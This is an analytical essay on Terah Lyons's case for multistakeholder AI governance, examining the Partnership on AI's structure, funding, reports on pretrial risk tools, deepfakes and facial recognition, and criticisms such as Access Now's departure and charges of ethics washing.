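# Terah Lyons's case for multistakeholder AI governance

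## Who is Terah Lyons, and what is the Partnership on AI?

Terah Lyons is an American AI policy specialist who worked in the Obama White House, led a nonprofit and has been at the bank JPMorgan Chase since January 2024. She is best known for arguing that no single organisation or profession can work out alone how people should build and use AI, so companies, academics, campaigners and governments have to do it together. She told a congressional subcommittee in April 2018 that this is necessary because progress will slow and people will get hurt if a gap opens between the organisations developing AI and the people it affects (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018).

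Lyons was speaking as executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up in 2016. She called it a multistakeholder body, meaning an organisation in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments work out norms together. Civil society groups here are organisations outside government and business, such as charities and human rights or advocacy groups.

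A trade association also brings rivals together, but its members all come from one industry, and they pay it to advance that industry's interests, often by lobbying. When the Partnership's founders announced the group, they said it "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies" (Fortune, 2016). But in eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, the reporter qualified this with "for the moment at least", and Lyons told Congress that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation but did intend to be a resource for policymakers. Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, thought the member companies stood to gain by combating negative public attitudes to AI together, which is ordinary trade association work. The Partnership differs most clearly from a trade association in that nonprofit and academic members belong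 alongside the companies and hold half the board seats.

The Partnership also differs from a company's own ethics board, which sits inside one firm that picks its members and can close it down. Lyons told Congress that the Partnership was independent, and that its Partners (member organisations) contributed to its decisions collectively and never dictated them individually. Her description does not establish how well the Partnership's internal rules secured this. A legislature gives a regulator its powers, and the regulator can penalise companies that break its rules. The Partnership has no such powers and instead issues best practices, which are recommended ways of building or using AI that no law requires anyone to follow.

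### The White House initiative of 2016

Lyons graduated from Harvard and held a fellowship with its engineering school in Cape Town. From 2015 to 2017, she was policy advisor to the US Chief Technology Officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. According to the biography attached to her testimony, she covered AI, robotics, drones and automated vehicles, and advised on diversity in the technology industry.

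The part of that work that bears most on her later argument is the Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, announced a series of public workshops and a working group drawn from across the federal agencies. Felten, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the aim was to learn more about the benefits and risks of the technology. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) spoke of four workshops when it asked the public for written comments that June. In the end there were five, and the dates and hosts are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the official report that came out of the process under the same title as Felten's post:

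| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
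| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington event online. Government staff also attended separate meetings that the co-hosts ran alongside each workshop. The request for information closed on 22 July with 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) announced in a joint post that OSTP was publishing all of them. The report followed on 12 October. On regulation, it advised officials to begin by asking whether existing rules already covered a risk.

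Biographies of Lyons differ on how large a part she played. The report lists her as executive secretary of the subcommittee that developed it, below its two co-chairs, Felten and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Her 2018 biography says she helped to "establish and direct" the initiative, and the Obama Foundation's *Terah Lyons*, a 2023 speaker's profile, says she co-directed it. MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*, a profile written after she joined the bank, says she "directed the first country-level AI policy strategy" for the US government. The more modest versions fit the 2016 documents better. She was a senior organiser who worked alongside Felten, and two more senior officials, John Holdren and Megan Smith, signed the covering letter.

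That letter already contains the outline of Lyons's later argument. Holdren and Smith wrote that AI would go on improving the world as long as industry, civil society and government worked together. But in the 2016 process, officials consulted people outside government and then wrote the recommendations themselves. At the Partnership, people outside government would write them, and government agencies were not among the kinds of member that Lyons listed for Congress.

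### Mozilla, then the Partnership

Lyons left government in March 2017 and spent about seven months as a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. In October the Partnership on AI named her its founding executive director. At about the same time she published an essay on Medium, two paragraphs of which were reproduced in Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director*. In those paragraphs she wrote that people now saw dramatic effects from AI as inevitable but nobody knew what form they would take, that poor data could lead to discrimination against already marginalized groups, and that the methods for measuring such consequences were still immature.

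The organisation Lyons took over had existed for a year, at least on paper. According to eWeek, it grew out of informal discussions about a joint nonprofit that research scientists at the founding companies began in 2016. Lyons stressed this origin in her fullest interview, with the technology news site VentureBeat around August 2019. She said the founders were research leaders who had in some ways grown up together in academia, and that the companies' communications departments had not created the group. She attributed the slow start partly to rivalry among the firms, because the "six fiercest competitors in the sector" first had to agree a memorandum of understanding and then bring very different institutions to the table.

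Which six companies she meant depends on whether Apple counts as a founder. The companies announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), written for the AI laboratory DeepMind, names Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft as DeepMind's collaborators. That makes five corporate groups, since DeepMind belonged to Google. Apple joined on 27 January 2017, and the Partnership has counted it as a founding member ever since. In TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*, a spokeswoman explained that Apple had helped with the memorandum and the founding principles but could not formalise its membership in time for the September announcement. CNAS's *Terah Lyons*, a short biography on the think tank's website, adds the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), OpenAI and the MacArthur Foundation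 to the list of founders, but people from those three joined the board only in January 2017. The safest description is that five companies launched the Partnership and Apple, which had helped to plan it, joined later.

The January announcement also added six independent trustees alongside the six corporate ones. Until then, every named member of the Partnership had been a company. The independent trustees included Carol Rose of the ACLU, the Berkeley scholar Deirdre Mulligan and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI.

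Membership grew quickly after that. Twenty-two organisations joined in May 2017, according to eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*. Eight were companies, including Intel and eBay. Another 21 joined the 32 existing Partners in October, when Lyons was appointed. The total of 53 is consistent with the "more than 50" she reported to Congress the following April. By then, over 120 people from those organisations had joined the first working groups, on labour and the economy, on safety-critical AI, and on fairness, transparency and accountability. In November 2018, the Partnership on AI (2018) announced a group of new members that included the BBC, The New York Times and Samsung. Membership reached 100 organisations in 12 countries in September 2019, according to the Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible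 AI*. VentureBeat reported more than 100 at about the same time.

VentureBeat also described more than half of the members as human rights groups, which looks too generous. Of the 21 organisations that joined in October 2017, 17 were nonprofit or academic. Two of those, Amnesty International and Article 19, are human rights organisations in the usual sense, while at least eight are university departments or research centres. A nonprofit does not necessarily speak for people whom AI might harm. Lyons seems to have recognised this, since she told Congress that she wanted the Partnership's community to be more representative.

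### Four goals and eight tenets

The Partnership had four stated goals when Lyons testified:

- to develop and share best practices for researching, testing and fielding AI, in areas such as fairness, privacy and safety;
- to provide an open platform where researchers and other interested people can talk to each other directly, and to see that they have the knowledge and resources to take a full part;
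- to advance public understanding of AI, including its costs;
- to find and encourage ambitious uses of AI for socially beneficial ends.

The second goal contains the promise that sets the Partnership apart from a conference series. An advocacy group with a handful of staff needs more than an invitation to take part on the same terms as Google. In 2018 Lyons said the Partnership was developing a programme of support for such groups, called capacity building.

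Every Partner also shares eight tenets. The first four commit them to spread the benefits of AI to as many people as possible, to educate the public and listen to it, to keep research and dialogue on AI's implications open, and to make AI research accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. The fifth is to give business a voice, so that the concerns of particular industries are heard. Under the sixth, Partners work to protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, and make the technology robust. They also oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The goals of the last two are systems that people can understand and a culture of trust among AI scientists and engineers.

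Most of the tenets use verbs such as "seek", "strive" and "believe", so it is hard to say how a company could break one, except perhaps the clause on human rights. If Apple helped with the tenets before September 2016, the companies had probably settled much of the text before the independent trustees joined the board.

### After the Partnership

Lyons stepped down on 31 January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay, a board member from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, took over as acting director. In her farewell in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, she wrote that the Partnership had gone from "an experiment in multi-stakeholder design to a lasting institution".

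She then spent about three years in advisory work, including as a senior advisor on AI and geopolitics at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group and an executive in residence at the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners. She also advised the Administrative Conference of the United States on federal agencies' use of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Terah Lyons*, she sat on the steering committee of Stanford's AI Index, which tracks the state of the field, and had earlier served on the study panel of the university's One Hundred Year Study on AI.

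JPMorgan Chase hired Lyons in January 2024. She is now its Global Head of Artificial Intelligence and Data Policy and sits on the management team of its government relations department. Her job includes setting the bank's position on AI policy and engaging with others on its behalf. This is a normal corporate role, but it is very different from leading a group in which a bank would be one of many participants.

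### How far her record shows her own views

Lyons has put little on record about multistakeholder governance, and most of it dates from her years at the Partnership. Her 2018 testimony is the most complete statement of the argument. She gave it explicitly to provide the Partnership's perspective, and she attributed the beliefs and aims in it to "we" or to the Partnership. It therefore shows the case she was making but gives little evidence of where she might have differed from the Partnership's members. The same is true of her letter in the *Partnership on AI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). In that letter, written in January 2020, she said the Partnership was founded "two years ago", presumably counting from when it began to operate rather than from the 2016 announcement.

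The interviews are less formal and more useful for understanding her own thinking. VentureBeat pressed her on whether the Partnership served as cover for the industry, and she answered at length, though the site edited the conversation for brevity and clarity. Other hosts had ties to the Partnership. Farrar (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, interviewed her for the policy institute Chatham House in June 2019, three months before it became a Partner. Intel, a Partner since 2017, interviewed her on its podcast in *Public Policy with Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons* (2021), a few weeks before she left the Partnership.

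Lyons twice presented an opinion as drawn from her own background, both times about governments' lack of technical expertise. She told Farrar that, in her experience as a policymaker, governments have a "huge dearth of technical expertise". She told VentureBeat that it was "my personal perspective" that almost no government was prepared to make AI policy well, mostly because it lacked the technical capacity. This is the view we can most confidently attribute to Lyons herself, and it comes from her time in the White House, before she had an organisation to speak for.

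Her statements since 2024 need the opposite caution. In December 2025 she answered questions for *The Forum File*, the newsletter of the Financial Services Forum, a trade association for large banks, and called for "clear guardrails" and a "pro-innovation policy approach". She was speaking for JPMorgan Chase and said "we" throughout her answers on policy. Those answers are evidence of the bank's position, but they don't show whether she still holds the views she put to Congress in 2018.

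## How was joint norm-setting supposed to change what companies do?

Lyons never set her case out as a formal argument, but her statements as head of the Partnership fit together as one:

- On 18 April 2018, Lyons told Congress that a gulf between the organisations developing AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm.
- In the same testimony, she said that no single organisation or discipline could determine the solutions alone.
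- Around August 2019, she told VentureBeat that effective change at scale is possible only when the most empowered people and institutions sit at a table with the least empowered.

The conclusion is that companies, civil society and academics have to work out norms for AI together.

The first two premises are easy to accept and commit a company to very little. Lyons told Congress that every member had accepted the first as part of joining. The second implies that whoever writes the norms needs to hear from many kinds of people. But a government can hear from them in workshops and then write the recommendations itself, as the White House did in 2016.

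The third premise is the one that calls for a body like the Partnership, but Lyons offered little evidence for it. Her example of a conversation that nobody else was brokering was a working group on AI-generated media, which brought social media platforms together with organisations like the BBC and The New York Times. These participants are not among the least empowered. Bringing the parties together could also be necessary for change and still change nothing, so she needed to explain how their discussions would lead the companies to make different decisions.

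### Seats, chairs and vetoes

Her account starts with the Partnership's own rules. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit and nonprofit members, according to Partnership on AI's undated web page *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which rotates between them. If the board decides by simple majority, the nonprofit directors can block a plan by voting together but need at least one company's vote to pass one. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, as chair every year from 2017 to 2020. The vice chair was Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation.

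The directors approve the Partnership's overall research strategy and every new member, so equal seats gave the nonprofit side half the control over those decisions. However, the directors do not decide what individual projects conclude, and they have no say over what companies such as Facebook and Amazon release.

Below the board, each working group had two co-chairs, one from a for-profit Partner and one from a nonprofit. Lyons told Congress that this would help give every member a seat at the table. Co-chairs can usually shape which questions a group takes up and which drafts it debates, so this rule may have given nonprofits more influence over the recommendations than the board seats did. Co-chairing is also a lot of work for a small charity's staff.

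The promise that Partners would contribute to the Partnership's positions but "never individually dictate" them rules out control by one company, but not pressure from several at once. Joint pressure seems the more likely danger, because the founding firms compete for customers but share an interest in avoiding costly standards.

Lyons went further in the VentureBeat interview, saying that companies could not veto work that might make them look "less than great". She also said that although the industry held a lot of the power, that power was "equalized in the conversations that we're having". The governance page supports her claim about the veto, at least in principle. It says that keeping directors out of project decisions stops them from dictating recommendations, even when a recommendation goes against the founding companies' profit interests.

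But a company without a veto can still ignore a report. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) examined public consultations that AI companies run themselves, such as Meta's experiments with citizen assemblies. They argued that the firms keep the right to judge whether a recommendation is legitimate or feasible, and warned that firms may leave contentious matters off the agenda, intentionally or not. The Partnership was less exposed to the second problem because its nonprofit members helped set the agenda, but each company still decided for itself what to do with the advice.

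### Who paid for it

The founding companies supported the Partnership at first with grants lasting several years, and each for-profit Partner makes an annual contribution. ProPublica has the totals for Lyons's time there, given here in millions of US dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
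| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |

Reserves like these give an organisation some freedom to displease its funders. The Partnership's net assets at the end of 2018 would have covered almost two years of spending at the 2019 rate, so it could probably have survived losing any one company's funding. But it spent more than it received in every year from 2019 to 2023, and by the end of 2023 its net assets had fallen to $6.6 million.

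Partnership on AI's tax return for 2020, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), lists 14 large donors without their names. Together they gave about $7.05 million of the year's $7.3 million in contributions. The largest gave $1.1 million. Seven gave exactly $400,000 each, which looks like a set rate, perhaps for the founding companies, though nothing in the return confirms that.

Some of the 14 may well have been foundations. An older version of the Partnership on AI's governance page, from when Meta was called Facebook, lists six philanthropic funders: Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan. The corporate share under Lyons is therefore unknown.

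The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot reserve for a particular programme. This safeguard makes it difficult for a company to pay for a convenient finding, but a company can still give less the next year. With 14 donors supplying about 97% of contributions, the staff will be aware of that risk. Tax filings can't show whether worry about it ever changed a report.

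Foundations are the only members on the nonprofit side with similar leverage. The MacArthur Foundation had both a seat and money to give, and its grants page, *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*, lists another $750,000 for the Partnership in 2025. An advocacy group with no money to give can only threaten to leave, and the digital rights group Access Now did leave in 2020.

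### Power and the cost of taking part

Lyons acknowledged that the members were not equals. When VentureBeat suggested in 2019 that discussions of AI ethics were really about power, she agreed that power was "one of if not the central question". She considered the lack of diversity among the people who build AI a "step zero" problem, because it determines who takes part in decisions and what those decisions reflect.

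She had made a related point at the 2018 hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). She told the subcommittee that bias enters AI systems through the data and through the algorithms, which depend on who builds them. It can then do the most damage to at-risk communities that had no part in developing the technology.

She also talked about power within companies. Employees had been organising at technology firms that year and the year before, and she called this a big theme to "be watchful for", without endorsing it. She did not connect organising to her theory in the interview, but it is relevant because the theory relies on engineers and researchers to change their employers from the inside, and organising is one of the few ways they can put pressure on managers who disagree with them.

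Her remedy for the imbalance between organisations was the capacity building she had described to Congress. In 2019 she said that civil society groups "just really can't show up" without compensation and other support. Cohen and Suzor agree. They describe participation as costly and slow, and think that firms wanting more of it will probably have to cover the direct costs for people who are not already involved.

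How much did the Partnership actually spend on this? According to the 2020 tax return, Partnership on AI paid out $222,869 in grants, up from $127,500 the year before. That was 2.6% of its spending, and most of it went to universities:

| Recipient | Amount | Recorded purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $125,551 | Research fellowship |
| First Draft | $20,000 | Honorarium for nonprofit participation |
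| University of Cambridge | $15,168 | Research fellowship |
| WITNESS | $12,500 | Co-chair sponsorship |
| American Psychological Association | $12,500 | Co-chair sponsorship |
| Black in AI | $12,000 | Workshop sponsorship |
| Open Imagery Network | $10,000 | Workshop sponsorship |
| CCAT-LAT | $10,000 | Event sponsorship |

Only the payments to First Draft, WITNESS and the American Psychological Association are plainly for taking part in the Partnership's work. They total $45,000, about half of one percent of what it spent that year. This probably understates its support, because Lyons used "capacity building" for a broad range of activities, some of which would appear in the accounts as staff time, and the pandemic had removed most of the travel costs the Partnership might otherwise have covered. Even so, the sums look small given that she meant them to "level the playing field" between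 charities and some of the richest companies in the world.

### From the meeting room to the product

Lyons expected engineers and researchers to carry the recommendations back into their companies. She told VentureBeat that they were best placed to make change because they make decisions about AI tools every day, and that the Partnership's job was to find the well-intentioned ones and give them the tools, resources and information they needed. She was confident in them partly because she knew them, and described the research community as close-knit and as having "a lot of moral clarity".

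Joint norm-setting should work well when a company does harm because its staff don't know better, but it is less promising when the harmful practice makes money. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher, also testified at the 2018 hearing. When a congresswoman asked him why more companies didn't use techniques that protect personal data, he answered that the techniques take enormous skill, and that some companies want to collect and see the data because it is part of their business model. The Partnership could ease the shortage of skill by spreading knowledge. But well-informed engineers can't change the business model, and the research leaders who founded the Partnership did not necessarily decide what their companies sold.

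The last step in Lyons's argument is that organisations would "feel compelled to enact these standards they're setting because they're helping to set them", which she told VentureBeat was the "whole idea". This has some merit, because a company that has helped write a standard understands it and can't easily call it unworkable, and the nonprofits that helped write it know exactly what the company agreed to.

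Companies also choose what to agree to. If they sign up only to standards they already meet or can easily meet, compliance will be high but behaviour will barely change. High compliance is therefore poor evidence for Lyons's theory. Better evidence would be a company adopting a demanding practice it had resisted before the discussions began. Lyons claimed only that co-writing norms provides accountability "to a certain extent", alongside other mechanisms the Partnership was still trying to develop. She also accepted that people might come to see the organisation as toothless or as a fig leaf for industry.

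Outside pressure was one of those other mechanisms. In her oral statement to the subcommittee, Lyons said that good intentions were not enough and that the Partnership hoped to give policymakers and the public the information they needed to "hold technologists accountable". She also told VentureBeat that the Partnership was a "learning community" that asked companies to be more vulnerable than they were used to and to bring it their hardest questions. These aims are in tension, because companies are more likely to be open if what they admit is kept private, which would prevent the public from holding them accountable for it.

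Gary Shapiro, who led the Consumer Technology Association, described a different source of pressure at the same hearing. His association had brought together makers of wearable health devices, who agreed on voluntary privacy rules that included clear language, a way to opt out and no selling of data without permission. Shapiro was hardly a neutral judge, but this looks like a success for co-written standards. He also said, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform transcript, that "sometimes the concern that government will act does drive industry to act". If that was true of the wearables rules, the companies may have agreed to them mainly to keep regulators away, and having written the rules themselves would explain much less of their behaviour than Lyons's theory requires.

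The Partnership has since added a way to track how companies use its advice. Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, an undated page written after Lyons left, describes pilot projects in which organisations test recommendations and report the results. The Partnership also promises regular public reports on progress in Partners' practices. This partly addresses the lack of evidence for her theory, but participating organisations assess their own practices and decide which of their systems to improve.

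## What did the Partnership achieve under Lyons, and where did it fall short?

The Partnership published a good deal during Lyons's three years in charge, and some of it was blunt about AI's failings. But its recommendations are much easier to find than evidence that anyone acted on them, and the public record has no clear example of a company adopting a demanding practice that it had resisted.

### Pretrial risk scores

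The Partnership's first research report, in April 2019, was about software that American courts use to help decide whom to keep in jail before trial. These risk assessment tools are statistical models, usually much simpler than modern AI systems, that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. California had recently passed a law, Senate Bill 10, to abolish cash bail and require the tools instead. Between 30 and 40 Partners contributed to Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which contains ten minimum requirements:

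| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and bias | Data that measure what they are supposed to measure; bias measured and reduced; separate predictions kept separate |
| Use by people | Predictions that are easy to interpret; estimates of uncertainty; training for judges, lawyers and clerks |
| Governance | Thresholds that reflect public policy; designs and data open to outside review; records that let defendants contest a score; regular independent audits |

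The Partnership concluded that no existing risk assessment tool would meet properly set standards on all ten of its requirements. It also said courts should not detain anyone based on a score alone, without a prompt individual hearing.

The Partnership said policymakers could either stop using the tools for detention until the problems were fixed or try to improve them. VentureBeat's 2019 description of this as a call to suspend the tools is a little too strong. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, wrote on his homepage that the members had agreed on the requirements but not on whether such tools could ever be appropriate.

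There is little sign that any government changed course because of the report. California's law was already on hold when the report came out, because a referendum on it had qualified that January for the 2020 ballot. In 2020, the federal Bureau of Prisons used an algorithm to choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic, although the Partnership opposed such uses. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and leading backer of pretrial tools, agreed with the Partnership's principles within days but continued to defend well-tested tools in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). That may mean the requirements were sensible, or that a supporter of the tools could accept them without giving up much. Many Partners had worried that governments would set standards that were easy to meet.

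Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a Partner organization, criticized an earlier stage of this work in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame wrote that in November 2018 Partnership staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to California's Judicial Council on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. They opposed the tools altogether, partly because arrest and conviction records are a poor guide to how people behave. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say".

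Staff added a line to the statement saying that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention without a hearing. Ochigame called the concession meek. But the April report went further, adopting the point as a general principle and finding every existing tool inadequate. The critics may have influenced the Partnership more than they realised, though no public document explains why its position became firmer.

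### Documentation and deepfakes

ABOUT ML aimed to get developers to document their machine learning systems consistently. The Partnership opened a first draft to public comment in 2019. It then planned to spend October to December collecting views from groups underrepresented in technology, using a consultation method from the University of Washington. ABOUT ML was probably the Partnership project that best suited Lyons's theory, because engineers can change how they document a system without asking their employer to give up a product.

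By January 2021 ABOUT ML had produced a collection of documentation that organisations were already using, according to Lyons and Horvitz, and had begun a study of how to include more people in AI development. The collection shows that some organisations were documenting their systems, but not that they started because of ABOUT ML.

The work on AI-generated media led to a more visible project, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook launched in September 2019 with the Partnership, Microsoft and academics from eight universities, according to Meta. The contest offered $1 million in prizes for software that could recognise deepfakes, which are videos doctored or generated with AI. Contestants trained their software on 115,000 short videos made with paid actors.

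The Partnership's role in the contest was closer to that of an adviser, though VentureBeat later wrote that it oversaw the contest. Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity* describes a steering committee that helped shape the scoring, leaderboard, entry requirements and rules on access to the finished models. The committee's members included Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, the BBC, The New York Times and the human rights group WITNESS. The committee also wanted the results to become tools for journalists and fact-checkers, and WITNESS pressed for attention to people outside the US and Europe.

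Kahn (2020) reported that the contest's winning software could tell a real video from a fake only 65% of the time. The result was disappointing for detection research, but it is little evidence of how well the Partnership did, since the Partnership did not build the software. The committee may well have improved the contest's design. Still, the contest is weak evidence for Lyons's theory, because a company can support research into deepfakes without changing its own products.

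### Facial recognition

The Partnership was much more cautious on facial recognition. In February 2020, after a series of workshops with Partners, it published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*. The paper explains how systems detect a face, verify a person's identity and identify an unknown person, and it lists questions for policymakers to ask. It takes no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

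Partners were on both sides of that question. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, as VentureBeat reported that October. A researcher at Amnesty still saw value in the paper, calling shared terminology "a vital first step towards concrete action" in Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020). But the Partnership never went on to take such action.

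Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership assessed topics case by case, looking for where it could have the most impact. She said it would not always be in the best position to take a stance, but even then it could make the debate better informed.

In December 2019, Ochigame had suggested a different explanation for the Partnership's choices. None of the major member firms sold pretrial tools, and the market for them was small, so a concession there cost the firms little. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were all in the much larger facial recognition market. Ochigame wrote this before the facial recognition paper came out, so applying it to the Partnership's 2020 decision is an inference.

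Lyons's reason is hard to reconcile with the Partnership's membership. The Partnership had no power over judges or state legislatures, but Amazon and Microsoft were founding members. If a body like this has influence anywhere, it should be over its own members' products. The debate over facial recognition was also no more crowded than the one over pretrial tools. Four American cities had banned some uses of facial recognition by the end of 2019, but 115 civil rights and technology policy organisations had signed a joint statement on pretrial tools before the Partnership commented on them.

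Disagreement among the Partners does not explain the difference either. They were also divided over pretrial tools, but the Partnership wrote requirements that both sides could accept. It could have tried the same for police use of facial recognition.

Commercial interests explain well why the Partnership did not call for a ban on facial recognition, but they do not fully explain why it recommended nothing at all. Ochigame reported that Microsoft was lobbying for mild laws on the technology, such as mandatory tests for bias, so at least one large seller could have accepted minimum requirements.

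Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A week earlier, a congressional subcommittee had called Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google monopolies, and all four were members of the Partnership. The Partnership did have a project on sharing AI's economic gains more widely, but that subject is less awkward for those companies.

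Companies could have influenced the Partnership's choice of projects without a veto, which Lyons said they lacked. Partnership on AI's *Our Approach*, an undated page from after her time, lists Partners' commitment, for example through funding, among its criteria for new projects. If staff used a similar criterion in 2020, they might never have started a project that the largest funders disliked. Members' commercial interests probably limited what the Partnership said about facial recognition, but this is an inference from a few topics, and no public document shows a company blocking a recommendation.

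In June 2020, during the largest protests in American history, Amazon and Microsoft both announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to the police. The Partnership had not asked them to, and the timing suggests that public pressure influenced them far more than its workshops did.

### Access Now leaves

In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned after about a year as a Partner. In a polite letter to the Partnership's leaders, it thanked them for the chance to learn from other members but directly challenged Lyons's account of how the organisation worked.

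Access Now wrote that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play" in the Partnership. Access Now had joined hoping to influence companies, but it had not found that the Partnership changed their attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It could not use the Partnership's publications either. As a human rights organisation, it wanted the law to forbid certain uses of AI, and it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It did not think the Partnership's output could ever match those positions.

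The complaint about publications would apply even to a Partnership that worked perfectly. A body that seeks agreement between campaigners and the companies selling a technology will rarely recommend banning it, and a group that wants a ban may be right to spend its time elsewhere. The complaint about companies is a more serious problem for Lyons's theory, because Access Now was one of the organisations meant to influence them. But Access Now was only one member, with a year's experience, and it could not see every decision that companies made internally.

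Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice "takes a lot of time". The Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, she said, and its groundwork was starting to produce "incremental choices" by corporate members. As examples, she cited the participation of companies such as Facebook and Microsoft in the deepfake contest, and the Partnership's work on fairness, accountability and transparency, which she thought had influenced how participants handled those problems internally. She expected more results over the following year.

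Lyons declined to name the companies in the fairness examples, so nobody outside can check them. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a paper. When VentureBeat covered the pretrial report in 2019, the Partnership researcher Alice Xiang would not identify contributors either. Confidentiality may have made companies more willing to talk, but it left Lyons with no evidence she could make public to show that the discussions had worked.

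Other well-known human rights and digital rights groups are no longer members. In its annual report for 2025, Partnership on AI (2026) lists the ACLU, Article 19 and JPMorgan Chase as Partners, but not Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch. It gives no reasons, so these absences are not evidence of further protests. Companies provided 53% of the year's revenue, according to the same report.

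### The charge of ethics washing

In 2019, VentureBeat put to Lyons the charge that the Partnership was ethics washing, or using ethics activities to improve companies' images without changing what they do. She conceded that people might see the Partnership that way, but said "all you really have to do is look at it". She argued that the work stood for itself because the Partnership's community was inclined to challenge the technology industry's biases.

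The Partnership had produced little by that point. It had published the pretrial report and the first draft of ABOUT ML. VentureBeat wrote in its introduction to the interview that the group "hasn't done much since launch".

Ochigame's essay, published a few months later, made the strongest version of this charge. Ochigame argued that technology companies accept voluntary principles, or laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that restrict or ban a profitable product, and that talk of "ethical AI" helps them by keeping attention on the adjustments. On this view, a nonprofit that joins the Partnership lends the companies legitimacy even if it consistently argues against them. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote in an email that no nonprofit had any power in the Partnership. Ochigame urged Ito to withdraw the Media Lab, but the lab stayed.

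That email overstates the case, since nonprofits held half the board seats. Ochigame was also hardly neutral, having volunteered with a group that wants to abolish prisons. But the essay quotes messages from the time, and some of the doubts came from insiders. Ochigame described a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing" and said their original intentions had been better. Neither responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

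The broader argument is difficult to test because almost anything short of a call for a ban would fit it. Silence on facial recognition would count as protecting a product, and criticising pretrial tools without rejecting them would count as protecting the idea that technical fixes are enough. The narrower charge, that companies improved their image without changing their conduct, depends on evidence about their conduct, and the Partnership published very little of it.

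### How similar bodies have done

Other industries have used multistakeholder bodies since the 1990s to deal with problems such as sweatshop labour and deforestation. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) sums up a decade of research on 40 of them, from Fairtrade International to the Forest Stewardship Council. Together they involved more than 10,000 companies and over 50 governments. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, concluded that such bodies had failed as a way to protect people's rights or hold companies accountable.

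Its researchers found that these bodies:

- had been influential, but were losing credibility;
- entrenched corporate power, with only 13% including affected people in their governing bodies;
- often adopted weak or narrow standards;
- did too little to detect abuses or enforce their rules;
- did not give victims effective remedies;
- had little evidence of impact, as only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on rights holders in the previous five years.

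The Partnership was not in the sample, and only one of the 40 bodies worked in technology. All of them set international standards and had some way of assuring outsiders that members complied, which the Partnership lacked under Lyons. If bodies that monitor their members cannot hold them accountable, a body without monitoring is unlikely to do so. But Lyons called the Partnership a learning community, and MSI Integrity thought multistakeholder bodies were good at learning, building trust and experimenting. It also thought they could achieve good results where companies were genuinely committed to change, but little once that goodwill broke down.

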